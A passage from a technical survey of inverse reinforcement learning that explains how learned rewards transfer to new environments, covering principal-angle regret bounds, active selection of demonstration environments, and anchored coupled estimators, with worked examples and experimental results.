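To see this, we split r̂ − r into a part in the source's shaping subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has length at most √(2ε̂/σ) because the reward fits the expert well. The shaping part can be as long as D, but its distance from the target's shaping subspace is at most D sin θ_max. The distance between the rewards in the target is therefore at most √(2ε̂/σ) + D sin θ_max, and the upper bound in the lemma converts this into a bound on regret.

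Better data reduce only the first term in the maximum. The second depends on the two environments and the size of the reward class, so it remains even if the observer knows the expert's policy exactly. This theorem is consistent with the earlier one, which rules out exact transfer to a whole neighborhood, because that result allowed shaping terms of any size, while this one limits them through D and allows some regret.

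In the earlier van example, the pedals are swapped at random on a small share of steps. The van is equally likely to start slow or fast, λ = 1, and the driver gets 0.5 for each fast step. The reward class contains all rewards whose absolute values add up to at most 1, so D = 2. If the pedals are swapped on 0.1 percent of steps, the largest angle is 0.04 degrees, and the theorem limits the regret to 0.009 per step for a reward that fits the ordinary van's driver exactly. At 1 percent, the limit is 0.87, which is more than the 0.5 per step the driver can earn at most from speed. The actual regret is far smaller than the limit. At 0.1 percent, the worst reward in the class that fits the driver exactly loses only about 0.0000001 per step.

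### The size of the constants

The guarantees are this loose because η and σ have to cover the worst case. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate both constants for two regularizers, Shannon entropy and the Tsallis entropy with parameter 1/2, 2(Σ √π(a|s) − 1), which is more common in bandit problems. Both regularizers are steep, but Tsallis entropy gives bad actions more probability. If one of two actions has a Q-value 10 lower than the other and λ = 1, an agent takes it 0.005 percent of the time with Shannon entropy and about 0.8 percent with Tsallis entropy.

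This matters because the observer learns how bad an action is from how often the expert takes it. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon and R the largest absolute reward in the class. The smallest action probability can then be as low as

- exp(−2Rh/λ)/|A|^(1+h) in the bound for Shannon entropy, and
- 1/((2R/λ + 3√|A|)h)² in the bound for Tsallis entropy.

The first falls exponentially with the horizon and the second only quadratically. Inserting the resulting constants into the theorem for two experts gives, for λ < D,

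Shannon: ε = ε̂ · 2h²D|S||A|^(2+h) exp(2Rh/λ) / (ν_min² λ sin²(θ₂/2))

Tsallis: ε = ε̂ · 4√2 h⁵D|S||A|²(2R/λ + 3√|A|)³ / (ν_min² λ sin²(θ₂/2))

The following table evaluates the factor in front of ε̂ for two states and two actions with the same reward class as before. It assumes λ = 1, equal starting probabilities, and a second angle of 90 degrees, the most favorable case:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Shannon entropy | Tsallis entropy |
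|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10⁷ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹² |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 × 10¹²⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The guarantee for Tsallis entropy is better by many orders of magnitude at long horizons but worse at the shortest. An observer cannot choose the regularizer to get the better guarantee, because the regularizer describes how the expert behaves. A lower temperature makes both factors larger, since a more decisive expert takes bad actions less often.

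For the light and heavy cars, the small angle raises the Shannon factor to about 10²¹, but the real loss can be much smaller than this suggests. Suppose the driver gets 0.5 for each fast step and the observer learns a reward of 0.45 for pressing, which reproduces the light car's policy exactly. This reward gives the heavy car's driver a regret of 0.0002 per step. In a light car with swapped pedals, it causes a transfer regret of 0.1. This increase, by a factor of about 500, is far below 10²¹ but still enough to turn a good fit into a poor policy.

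Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their conditions as sufficient only, so a small second angle or a large factor does not prove that transfer will fail. They leave open which conditions are necessary and whether the bounds can be tightened. Without a steep regularizer, the lower bound in the lemma no longer holds, and a good fit is weak evidence that the rewards are close. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain in that case unless the reward class is smaller or the set of consistent rewards satisfies further assumptions.

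### How many demonstrations a good fit takes

The theorems start from a reward under which every expert has a regret of at most ε̂. To find one, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour minimize the sum of the experts' regrets over all rewards whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Their algorithm begins with an arbitrary reward and repeats three steps:

1. In each expert's environment, find a nearly optimal policy for the current reward and simulate trajectories from it.
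2. For every state-action pair, compare how often the simulated agents and the experts visit it.
3. Lower the reward where the agents go more often than the experts, raise it where they go less often, and project the result back onto the reward class.

The method outputs the average of the rewards from every step. This works because the regret of a fixed behavior is a convex function of the reward, and the difference in visits is the slope of that function.

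With K experts, the algorithm achieves the desired fit with probability at least 1 − δ if it has

N = 128K log(6|S||A|/δ) / ε̂²

trajectories from each expert and runs for 256K²/ε̂² rounds. Each trajectory needs to be only log(16K/ε̂)/log(1/γ) steps long, because later steps hardly count after discounting. For two experts, two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and 95 percent confidence, a regret of at most 0.01 per step takes about 16 million trajectories of 77 steps from each expert and 10 million rounds.

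The number of trajectories is proportional to 1/ε̂², and the ε̂ that a given transfer regret allows is proportional to sin²(θ₂/2). Halving a small angle therefore multiplies the required number by about sixteen. For the light and heavy cars, combining the two theorems with the Shannon factor gives 2 × 10⁴⁷ trajectories per expert to guarantee a transfer regret of at most 0.1. With swapped pedals, the copied reward loses 0.1 at a misfit of 0.0002. Even reducing the misfit to that level takes 40 billion trajectories by this formula.

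These numbers assume that the experts are exactly optimal for the true reward. If deviations from optimal behavior change the value of any reward in the class by up to ε_mis, the same guarantees hold with ε̂ + 2Kε_mis in place of ε̂. More demonstrations do not reduce the added term, and the theorem for two experts multiplies it by the same large factor that multiplies ε̂.

### Experiments on a windy grid

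Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used a 36-cell grid to test whether wider angles lead to better transfer. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and with probability β the wind pushes it one cell further. Unlike in the earlier wind experiment by Rolland and colleagues, the wind direction is fixed in each environment and is not part of the state, so the reward cannot depend on wind direction. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. The second principal angle between their environments widened as β rose from 0.01 to 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

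The researchers drew ten random rewards, each assigning 1 or −1 to a random set of ten state-action pairs, and computed the experts' policies with Shannon entropy and λ = 0.3. For each wind strength, the algorithm received between 1,000 and one million trajectories of 100 steps from each expert and ran for 30,000 rounds. Its reward class was so large that it was essentially unbounded. The targets were a grid with a south wind of strength 1 and a grid with no wind but rotated controls, where, for example, the command to go right moved the agent down.

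Stronger wind widened the angle, which brought the learned reward closer to the true one up to a constant and reduced the regret in both targets. The effect was larger with the rotated controls. More demonstrations also brought the learned reward closer to the true one. When the angle was small, the result depended heavily on the algorithm's random initial reward, because the demonstrations did too little to correct the parts of it that barely affected either expert.

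The experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect but gives little evidence about the constants. With rewards as large as this class allowed, the Shannon factor would be far too large for the bound to guarantee anything, yet transfer still improved steadily. Learning needed many demonstrations, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute to overfitting, since the algorithm tries to match the observed frequency of every state-action pair, including the random variation in a small sample. They suggest using a reward class with fewer dimensions, which leaves fewer frequencies to match.

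## Choosing source environments to reduce transfer regret

The bounds from principal angles treat the source environments as given, but an observer can often choose them. A robotics lab can easily change the friction of an object, while every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues therefore study how to choose the environment for the expert's next demonstrations. In each of n rounds, their observer picks one transition law from the available set and records m trajectories under it, to keep the largest transfer regret over the whole set small.

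The analysis assumes an entropy-regularized expert who acts for T steps without discounting. The reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ. With one feature per state-action pair, this form can represent any reward. The formulas below assume feature vectors with norm at most 1.

### What demonstrations reveal

Let V_P(θ) be the best regularized value under transition law P when the weights are θ. Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives F_P(θ) = ∇²V_P(θ), measures the information that demonstrations under P provide. For a change v in the weights,

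vᵀF_P v = (1/λ) E Σ Var[Q_v(sₜ,a)], summed over steps t.

Here Q_v(s,a) is the expected total of the extra reward after taking action a in state s and then following the optimal policy for θ. The variance is over that policy's choice of action. If the extra reward never makes one action better than another, the variance is zero and no number of demonstrations can reveal the extra reward. These undetectable directions come from potential shaping and from rewards at unreachable states, and they are the same for every θ. The identifiable subspace is the image of F_P, which consists of the directions perpendicular to the undetectable ones.

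A deadline makes some shaping terms slightly detectable in the demonstrations, because the final step leaves a remainder that affects the last few choices. The Hessian therefore has a small positive curvature along these terms.

The same matrix measures what an error costs. The value of a fixed policy is linear in θ, so its graph is the tangent to V_P at the weights for which that policy is optimal. Transfer regret is the gap between V_P and this tangent, and for a small error it is approximately

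regret ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ F_P(θ) (θ̂ − θ).

Suppose the observer already knows the light car driver's policy exactly, so that only w and a constant remain unknown. With discounting, the formula for the Hessian holds if each step has weight γᵗ. A new calculation for the true reward of 1 per fast step gives

| Car | Information about w | Approximate regret for w = −1 | Exact regret | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 in w |
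|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light car | 0 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |
| Heavy car | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 70,000 |
| Light car with swapped pedals | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 150 |

The observer should choose the swapped pedals next, because after 150 choices there, the observer will know w well enough for the heavy car too. If the 150 choices are made in the heavy car instead, the standard error of w is still 2.2, and an error that large can reverse the driver's behavior when the pedals are swapped.

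### From information to regret

Villin and colleagues estimate the weights by minimizing the sum of the expert's regrets in the environments observed so far. They first remove from each environment's data the directions that that environment cannot identify, so that random variation in the trajectories does not shift the estimate in those directions.

Their analysis builds on *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which studies this kind of estimate for a single environment. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 analysis, the number of trajectories needed to reduce the expert's regret under the learned reward to ε̂ was proportional to 1/ε̂². *Fast Rates* improves this to 1/ε̂ for rewards with a fixed number of features, once there are enough data. The error in the average features falls like 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories, and the error in the weights is roughly proportional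 to it. Because the loss is curved at its minimum, the excess regret is proportional to the square of that error, and so falls like 1/n.

The curvature depends on θ, which complicates the proof, but moving the weights by a distance x changes the curvature by at most a factor of exp(Rx), for a constant R. A matching lower bound shows that, with deterministic transitions and an expert who fits the model, no estimator of the weights can converge faster, apart from logarithmic factors. With random transitions, maximum likelihood might use the data better, but its objective is generally not convex, and it is unknown whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible rate.

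If the faster rate carried over to the discounted setting of the angle bounds, halving a small angle would multiply the required number of trajectories by about four instead of sixteen. The number would still depend on the angle, because the faster rate would only weakly constrain directions that hardly affect the expert in the source.

Villin and colleagues connect this error to other environments. Let G_k be the sum of the Hessians F_P(θ) for the environments chosen in the first k rounds, evaluated at the true weights. Their Lemma 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate θ_k satisfies

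(θ_k − θ)ᵀ G_k (θ_k − θ) ≤ β_k², where β_k² ≈ 40 d⋆ log(3d⋆km/(λδ)) / m,

in every round after enough information has accumulated. The true weights therefore lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate that is long in directions with little information. The effective dimension d⋆ equals λd when the transitions and the starting state are deterministic, where d is the number of dimensions that the available environments jointly identify. Randomness in the transitions can make it larger.

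Lemma 3.2 then bounds the regret in any available environment P:

regret(θ_k, P) ≤ g_k(P) β_k², where g_k(P) = max vᵀF_P v / vᵀG_k v.

The maximum is over all nonzero directions v in the joint identifiable subspace. Villin and colleagues call g_k(P) the information gain of P. It is large if the optimal policy under P is sensitive to a part of the reward that the earlier demonstrations revealed little about. The environment with the largest possible regret is then also the one from which the observer can learn the most.

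### The two-phase algorithm

The information gain depends on the true weights, so the observer needs a rough estimate before using it. The algorithm has a warm-up phase and an active phase:

1. Cycle through the available environments, recording m trajectories in each, until the estimate is reliable.
2. Compute the Hessian of every available environment at the estimated weights.
3. Observe the expert in the environment with the largest estimated information gain.
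4. Estimate the weights again from all the data, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

Theorem 3.6 covers the case where the warm-up takes at most half of the n rounds and m is at most d⋆T²/λ. With high probability, the final regret in every available environment is at most of order

d⋆ d / (nm),

up to logarithmic factors. The total number of trajectories is nm, so doubling it roughly halves the bound. An observer for whom changing the environment is expensive can record many trajectories per round without weakening the guarantee, up to the limit on m.

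The proof tracks the determinant of G_k on the joint identifiable subspace. Observing an environment with a large information gain multiplies this determinant by a large factor. But the determinant can grow only polynomially with the number of rounds, so its logarithm grows by at most about d log(km). The gains of the observed environments therefore cannot stay large, and since the algorithm always chooses an environment whose gain is within a constant factor of the largest, all gains fall roughly like d/k.

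The number of available environments affects how long the warm-up lasts but not this rate. If the observer only cycles through the environments, the bound contains their number instead of d, because most rounds may go to redundant environments. Active selection therefore has a better bound only if there are more environments than identifiable dimensions.

### Targets outside the available set

Theorem 3.7 extends the guarantee to any transition law P on the same states and actions. Under the same conditions, the regret is at most of order

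d⋆ d / (nm) + g_⊥(P) B²,

again up to logarithmic factors. B is the assumed limit on the length of the weight vector, and g_⊥(P) is the largest value of vᵀF_P v over unit directions v that no source reveals. More demonstrations reduce only the first term. To reduce the second, the observer needs a different set of source environments.

The second term makes the subspace condition for several experts quantitative. The condition holds exactly when g_⊥(P) = 0. Otherwise, g_⊥(P) measures how strongly the undetected changes can affect the target's policy. For an observer who has watched only the light car, both the heavy car and the car with swapped pedals violate the condition, but the same small error in w causes about 470 times as much regret with swapped pedals as with the heavy car.

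With one source whose identifiable subspace has the same dimension as the target's, g_⊥(P) is at most the largest eigenvalue of F_P times sin² θ_max, where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the two environments. The bias then has the same form as the D² sin² θ_max term in the earlier single-expert bound.

The short statement of the theorem omits a factor that can be very large. The full bound multiplies both terms by a function that grows almost exponentially in 2RB sin α, where α is the largest angle between the target's identifiable subspace and that of the sources. The factor is harmless if 2RB sin α is at most 1. In the experiments below, R is 202,000 and B is 1, so this condition holds only if α is less than 0.0002 degrees. At larger angles, the bias formula still shows which directions matter, but the theorem gives no useful numerical bound.

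### Choosing environments by expected regret

An earlier approach uses the possible regret directly. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability distribution over rewards, given the demonstrations so far. They choose the next environment by solving

max over P, min over π, of E[regret of π under P],

where the expectation is over rewards from this distribution. The minimum finds the best compromise policy for an environment, and the maximum finds the environment where even that compromise is expected to lose most. If the result is zero, the average reward under the distribution is optimal in every available environment. This criterion ignores uncertainty about rewards that never affect an optimal policy. It also avoids environments in which every policy does equally badly, since regret there is zero.

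In one experiment, the learner could rearrange the walls of a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, and it watched two trajectories per layout. After three layouts, it had found all three goals and most of the lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the demonstrations did not reveal the others.

For larger tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the distribution with a set of separate estimates from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, one for each environment observed so far. They tested this version in a continuous maze and on three simulated robots, with 20 environments available for demonstrations and 10 others for testing. All methods received 50 trajectories. The table gives the average return in the test environments, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert:

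| Task | Chosen by expected regret | Chosen at random | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using several environments helped in three of the four tasks, even when they were chosen at random. Careful selection added a clear benefit only in the maze and swimmer tasks. Copying the expert's actions scored 130 in the swimmer task, well above every learned reward, so a change in dynamics does not always make reward learning worthwhile.

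Villin and colleagues' method has no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs, and the number of policies it has to compute grows with the square of the number of rounds. To compare the information gains, it needs one optimal policy per available environment, which the reward estimation has already computed.

In both methods, the learner chooses the source environments, and in earlier work by Amin, Jiang and Singh it chooses the tasks. In machine teaching, a teacher who knows the reward selects the examples instead. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and Wu, 2026) extends this approach to several environments and to kinds of feedback other than demonstrations. It reports substantially lower regret in held-out environments than uniform teaching with the same feedback budget.

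### Experiments with active selection

Villin and colleagues first tested their algorithm on random environments with 20 states, 5 actions and 100 steps per trajectory. Each set contained 10 deterministic transition laws, and the learner observed one trajectory in each of 100 rounds. The researchers controlled the principal angles within each set. In evenly diverse sets, all pairs of environments differed by a similar amount. In unevenly diverse sets, some environments were nearly redundant and others were isolated.

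They then computed the largest regret over 1,000 unseen environments with random transitions. The results are averages over 20 runs, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Evenly diverse sources | Unevenly diverse sources |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two-phase algorithm | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through all sources | 3.15 | 19.59 |
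| Copying the expert from one source | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Learning a reward from one source | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Selection mattered little when all sources were about equally informative, and the active rule chose them almost equally often. In the unevenly diverse sets, the rule mostly chose the most isolated environment and those most similar to the rest, and it reduced the worst regret by about a third compared with cycling through the sources. With a single source, the learned reward did worse than a copy of the expert's policy. This fits the earlier result that, with one expert and an unrestricted reward class, exact transfer is guaranteed only where copying the policy would work just as well.

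Unlike the version in the main theorem, the version with the best results skips the warm-up and measures information gain with a log-determinant, which combines all directions rather than using only the one with the largest ratio. The theorem also holds for the log-determinant, but only after a warm-up. Selecting by the largest ratio, again without a warm-up, gave 15.23. Choosing the whole sequence of environments before seeing any demonstration gave between 12.64 and 15.14, depending on the measure.

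The second test used sets of 100 mazes with 49 cells each, in which the expert received rewards for waiting at one of three goals. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case regret that cycling reached with 100. The two-phase algorithm matched the version without a warm-up after about 60 trajectories. Choosing all mazes in advance did worse than cycling, so its good results on the random environments may not be typical.

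The active rule often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes are informative, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had described unsolvable mazes as yielding no information. An entropy-regularized expert who cannot reach a goal moves at random, which shows that all reachable cells have the same reward. It is less clear whether this works with people, who may search for an exit or give up.

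These experiments do not test the theorem's main claim about the number of environments. The random tasks had 10 environments and 100 state-action pairs, and the maze tasks had 100 environments and 245 pairs. In both cases, the number of identifiable dimensions almost certainly exceeded the number of environments, so the bound for active selection was no better than the bound for cycling. The observed advantage of active selection must come from features of these tasks that the worst-case analysis leaves out.

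### The warm-up and the other assumptions

The required length of the warm-up depends on the expert's unknown reward, so the learner cannot compute it. Villin and colleagues instead used a third of the budget, which is far less than their theory requires. The required information grows with R², where R = T(T + 1)/λ, or 202,000 for T = 100 and λ = 0.05. A single round adds at most T²/λ = 200,000 to the information in any direction. If the sources identify the reward up to a constant, a warm-up with one trajectory per round would therefore take more than a billion rounds at 95 percent confidence, compared with the 100 rounds in the experiments.

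Villin and colleagues also derive a warm-up bound that the learner can compute, but it contains the factor exp(RB), which here is exp(202,000). They call the warm-up conservative and suggest that active selection may do well without one because it begins with directions that earlier rounds have not covered, though no theorem yet applies to active selection without a warm-up.

The guarantee also assumes a known temperature. A wrong temperature rescales the inferred reward, and the extra regret grows with the square of the relative error. The proof only covers small errors, because the true and rescaled weights may differ by at most 1/R. In the experimental setting, with identifiable weights of length 1, the learner's temperature would have to be correct to within about 0.0005 percent to meet this condition.

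In a small environment, giving each state-action pair its own feature makes any reward linear, but the number of features, d, then grows with the size of the environment. A smaller set of features avoids this growth but must still be able to express the true reward. Villin and colleagues suggest learning the features with a neural network and computing the Hessian only for its last layer. They tested the method only in small environments where they could compute every optimal policy directly.

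## Estimating the target policy from one source

Many observers have demonstrations from only one environment, the source, and can't arrange others, but they can still collect data in the target environment, where they want to use the reward. In the setting Hao and colleagues study, the expert acts only in the source. In the target, the observer records only which states follow which actions, with no expert and no observed rewards. The transition law, discount factor and temperature may all differ between the two. Hao and colleagues ask how errors in the learned reward affect the target policy, and whether it helps to estimate the reward and the policy together.

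### Selecting one reward with an anchor

A single expert leaves one free number per state, so Hao and colleagues fix one number per state in advance. They choose an anchor policy α and a function g, and require that

Σ α(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) in every state s, summed over actions a.

The anchor policy α doesn't have to be one that anyone actually follows. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) introduced to inverse reinforcement learning the special case in which α always takes one action with a known reward, typically doing nothing for a reward of zero. Economists have long normalized payoffs in the same way. If α is uniform and g is zero, the rewards of the actions in each state add up to zero. An anchor can also come from data. In medicine, for example, α can be standard care, and g can be estimated from records of patients' outcomes under it.

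Let the source have temperature 1, discount factor γ₁ and transition law P₁. The anchored reward then follows from two equations:

q₁(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ₁ Σ P₁(s'|s,a) Σ α(b|s') q₁(s',b)

r(s,a) = q₁(s,a) − Σ α(b|s) q₁(s,b) + g(s)

The first equation is an ordinary Bellman equation for the policy α with reward log π − g, so it has exactly one solution. Averaging the second equation over α gives g, as required. To see that r is consistent with the expert, let v(s) = −Σ α(b|s) q₁(s,b). Substituting the first equation into the second then gives log π plus the shaping term of v, which is the form of every consistent reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that only one consistent reward satisfies a given anchor.

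For the light car, suppose α always eases and the observer knows the true reward for easing, which is 0 when slow and 1 when fast. Then q₁ is −12.4 in the slow state and −13.4 in the fast state, for both pedals. The second equation gives the true reward, 0 for each slow step and 1 for each fast step.

### Two estimators with the same solution

The target has transition law P₂, discount factor γ₂ and temperature λ₂. Its state-action values q₂ solve the soft Bellman equation

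q₂ = r + γ₂P₂Ω(q₂),

where Ω is the log-sum-exp with temperature λ₂, and the target policy is the softmax of q₂/λ₂. (Hao and colleagues also allow a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Plain entropy corresponds to a uniform reference, up to a constant.)

Two abbreviations turn everything into one system. Let Dq be q minus its average under α in each state, so that r = Dq₁ + g. Let Tq be q minus γ₁ times the expected value of q at the next step if the agent then follows α. With u = log π − g, the source and target residuals are

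b₁(q₁) = u − Tq₁

b₂(q₁,q₂) = Dq₁ + g + γ₂P₂Ω(q₂) − q₂

Both are zero at the true solution. The two-step estimator first looks for a q₁ that makes the estimated source residual small. It then treats the resulting reward as known and solves the target equation. The coupled estimator solves for q₁ and q₂ together, by finding a saddle point of

(β/2)‖q₁‖² + ½‖q₂‖² + ⟨l₁, b₁(q₁)⟩ + ⟨l₂, b₂(q₁,q₂)⟩.

It minimizes over q₁ and q₂ and maximizes over the multipliers l₁ and l₂, which penalize nonzero residuals. The norms and inner products are averages over the data from the relevant environment, and the observer chooses the weight β ≥ 0. The two-step estimator uses the same kind of objective, once for the source and once for the target.

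With unlimited data, the two estimators agree. Both must solve b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 0, because the multipliers could make the objective arbitrarily large if either residual were not zero. The first equation has exactly one solution because T is invertible. Given that solution, the second also has exactly one because γ₂ < 1. This is Proposition 3.2 of Hao and colleagues. Any difference between the methods therefore comes from how errors in finite data affect them.

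### Why coupling cancels the source residual

Suppose the source estimate is off by a small amount Δ. In the coupled objective, moving q₁ by Δ away from the solution produces three first-order changes:

β⟨q₁, Δ⟩ − ⟨l₁, TΔ⟩ + ⟨l₂, DΔ⟩.

At a saddle point, no small change in q₁ can lower the objective, so l₁ must make this sum zero for every Δ, leaving only second-order terms. The two-step method determines l₁ before using the target, so its l₁ balances only the first two terms and leaves the third, ⟨l₂, DΔ⟩. This is the contrast in Corollary 3.6.

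Theorem 4.1 reaches the same conclusion by eliminating the source equations from the joint system. What remains for the target is the corrected residual

b₂(q₁,q₂) + DT⁻¹b₁(q₁).

Since T⁻¹b₁(q₁) = T⁻¹u − q₁, the correction subtracts the Dq₁ contained in b₂ and puts DT⁻¹u in its place:

DT⁻¹u + g + γ₂P₂Ω(q₂) − q₂.

The source estimate q₁ no longer appears. In effect, the correction finishes solving the source equation. For example, suppose the fitted q₁ for pressing when slow is 0.5 too high in the light car, with easing as the anchor. The two-step method then gives that action a reward that is 0.5 too high. The same error leaves a source residual of −0.5, which the correction uses to remove the extra reward.

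Other errors do not cancel. Theorem 5.2 lists the first-order effects when the observer estimates both transition laws, and an appendix adds the effect of estimating the expert's policy:

| Error | Two-step estimator | Coupled estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Source transition law | remains | remains |
| Target transition law | remains | remains |
| Expert's policy | remains | remains, unless the observer adds a further correction |
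| Unsolved part of the estimated source equation | remains | cancels |

The last row matters only if the first step doesn't solve the estimated source equation exactly. In a small environment, this equation is a linear system that an observer with enough data on the anchor's actions can solve exactly, and the two estimators then agree to first order. Coupling is more useful when a restricted set of functions or incomplete training leaves a residual. Even then, it may not reduce the variance, because the residual can partly offset the error from the estimated transition law.

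### Coverage and error bounds

The data must cover the states and actions that matter for the calculation. Hao and colleagues express this through ratios, which compare how often a policy visits a state-action pair with how often the pair appears in the data. Three requirements stand out:

- The target data must cover the pairs that the optimal target policy visits. The largest ratio is κ₂.
- The source data must cover the pairs that the anchor policy would visit in the source. The largest ratio is κ₁.
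- For the coupled estimator, the source data must also cover the pairs that the optimal target policy visits in the target.

The two-step estimator replaces the last requirement with two similar ones. The source data must cover the target data, and the target data must cover a range of policies between the true policy and the estimated one.

The second requirement is easy to overlook, but an expert may rarely do what the anchor does. If the source data reflect the light car driver's long-run behavior, κ₁ is about 10 for an anchor that always eases and 1.8 for one that always presses. Similarly, using inaction as the anchor requires experts who often do nothing.

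The finite-sample bound assumes finite sets of candidate functions that include the true ones. It also treats the expert's policy as known. With n₁ source transitions and n₂ target transitions, the coupled estimator with β = 0 satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖q̂₂ − q₂‖² ≤ 4M₁ √(2 log(2N₁/δ)/n₁) + 4M₂ √(2 log(2N₂/δ)/n₂).

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of combinations of candidate functions. M₁ and M₂ grow with the coverage ratios and the effective horizons. The two-step bound has the same form and rates, with 8 in place of 4 and a different M₁, so the bounds alone are not enough to rank the methods.

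A second theorem converts value error into regret:

regret ≤ C‖q̂₂ − q₂‖, where C = B√(|A|κ₂) / ((1 − γ₂)λ₂√p).

B limits the size of the values, and p is the smallest action probability under the optimal target policy. Because the first bound is on the squared error, the regret guarantee shrinks only as n₁^(−1/4) + n₂^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data from each environment. Estimating the expert's policy adds another term that shrinks at the same rate. Villin and colleagues' bound for several sources shrinks as 1/n, but under different assumptions.

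The guarantee requires impractically large samples. If the target is the light car with swapped pedals, with γ₂ = 0.9, λ₂ = 1, perfect coverage and all values bounded by 7, the second term alone requires about 10²² target transitions to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. Actual errors can shrink much faster than the guarantee implies. Under additional smoothness conditions, Hao and colleagues show that the value error of both estimators falls like 1/√n when the two samples grow in proportion. For small errors, regret is proportional to the squared error.

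### The sepsis experiment

Hao and colleagues tested the estimators in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states. The eight actions are the possible combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The transition probabilities differed only slightly between source and target, with an average total variation distance of 0.015 between the distributions over next states. The discount factor rose from 0.95 to 0.975, and the target temperature was 0.05, 0.2 or 0.4. The anchor was no treatment, with its reward set to the expected outcome in the source.

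The target data comprised 25,000 episodes of 20 steps, and the source data between 2,500 and 12,500. A third method started from the two-step solution and then corrected it jointly. The table gives averages over 100 runs with the smallest source dataset:

| Measure | Target temperature | Two-step | Coupled | Two-step start, joint correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
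| Regret | 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 0.0571 |
| Regret | 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 0.0547 |
| Squared error of q₂, weighted by the data | 0.05 | 5.41 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| Squared error of state values, unweighted | 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Squared error of the source reward | 0.05 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 18.6 |

Coupling reduced the error in the state values by 92 percent but regret by only 1 to 4 percent. An error that raises the values of all actions in a state equally does not affect the policy. Coupling is therefore much more useful for predicting how well patients will do than for finding a treatment policy. Its advantage also shrank as the source data grew.

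Joint correction made the learned reward worse than the two-step reward. Every anchored reward is a comparison with no treatment, so an error in the value of no treatment affects the rewards of all other actions. The expert seldom chose no treatment in some states, and the data-weighted error of q₁ barely reflected the problem. With β = 0, the coupled methods still did well in the target, but their estimates of the source reward got much worse. In another test, where the dynamics changed more (an average distance of 0.088), the coupled methods again did better on the target measures.

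The main runs used β = 100, while the two-step objective gives the corresponding term a weight of 1. The coupled method also estimated q₁ itself much better, with a squared error of 0.08, compared with 1.1 for the two-step method. This does not follow from the cancellation argument, so part of the advantage may come from how the methods were trained. The experiment did not include a two-step method that solves the estimated source equation exactly, although the functions were simple tables.

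Regret in this experiment is calculated with the anchored reward. The simulator also has an outcome reward, which is 1 for a discharge and −1 for at least two abnormal vital signs, but Hao and colleagues used it only to construct the expert and the anchor. The anchored reward stays fixed even when new dynamics change a treatment's expected outcome. The results therefore measure how well each method estimates a chosen target, but not whether the simulated patients recover more often.

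### When the anchor is wrong

The bounds have the same limit. Suppose the true average reward under α is g* and the observer assumes g. With unlimited data, the anchored reward converges to the true reward plus the source shaping term of

v = (I − γ₁P_α)⁻¹ (g − g*),

where P_α contains the source's transition probabilities between states under α. This follows from averaging the shaping term over α, which must give g − g*. The largest entry of v can be up to 1/(1 − γ₁) times the largest error in the anchor. An error that is the same in every state only adds a constant to the reward. Any other error is harmless if the source and target have the same shaping subspace, as with the van and the loaded van.

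Consider again an observer of the light car who uses easing as the anchor. The reward for easing when slow is correctly set to 0, but the observer has to guess the reward for easing when fast, which is really 1. In this car, w equals the error in that guess. The table shows what happens with swapped pedals if the observer knows the expert's policy and both transition laws exactly:

| Assumed reward for easing when fast | w | Pressing with swapped pedals | Regret under the true reward |
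|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 29% | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 33% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 50% | 0.98 |
| 0 | −1 | 71% | 3.8 |

Suppose the observer assumes 0 and estimates the driver's probability of pressing from n recorded choices, treating that probability as equal in both states. The expected regret is about 5/n under the anchored reward, but it stays at about 3.8 under the true reward however large n is. All four guesses fit the light car's driver perfectly, but choices by a second expert in the car with swapped pedals would soon show which guesses are wrong.

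## Experts who act without regularization

The light car's driver pressed the pedal 71 percent of the time, and from this the observer could infer how much worse easing was. A driver who maximizes reward without regularization always presses, so the observer can infer only that easing is no better than pressing, not how much worse it is.

### Inequalities instead of equations

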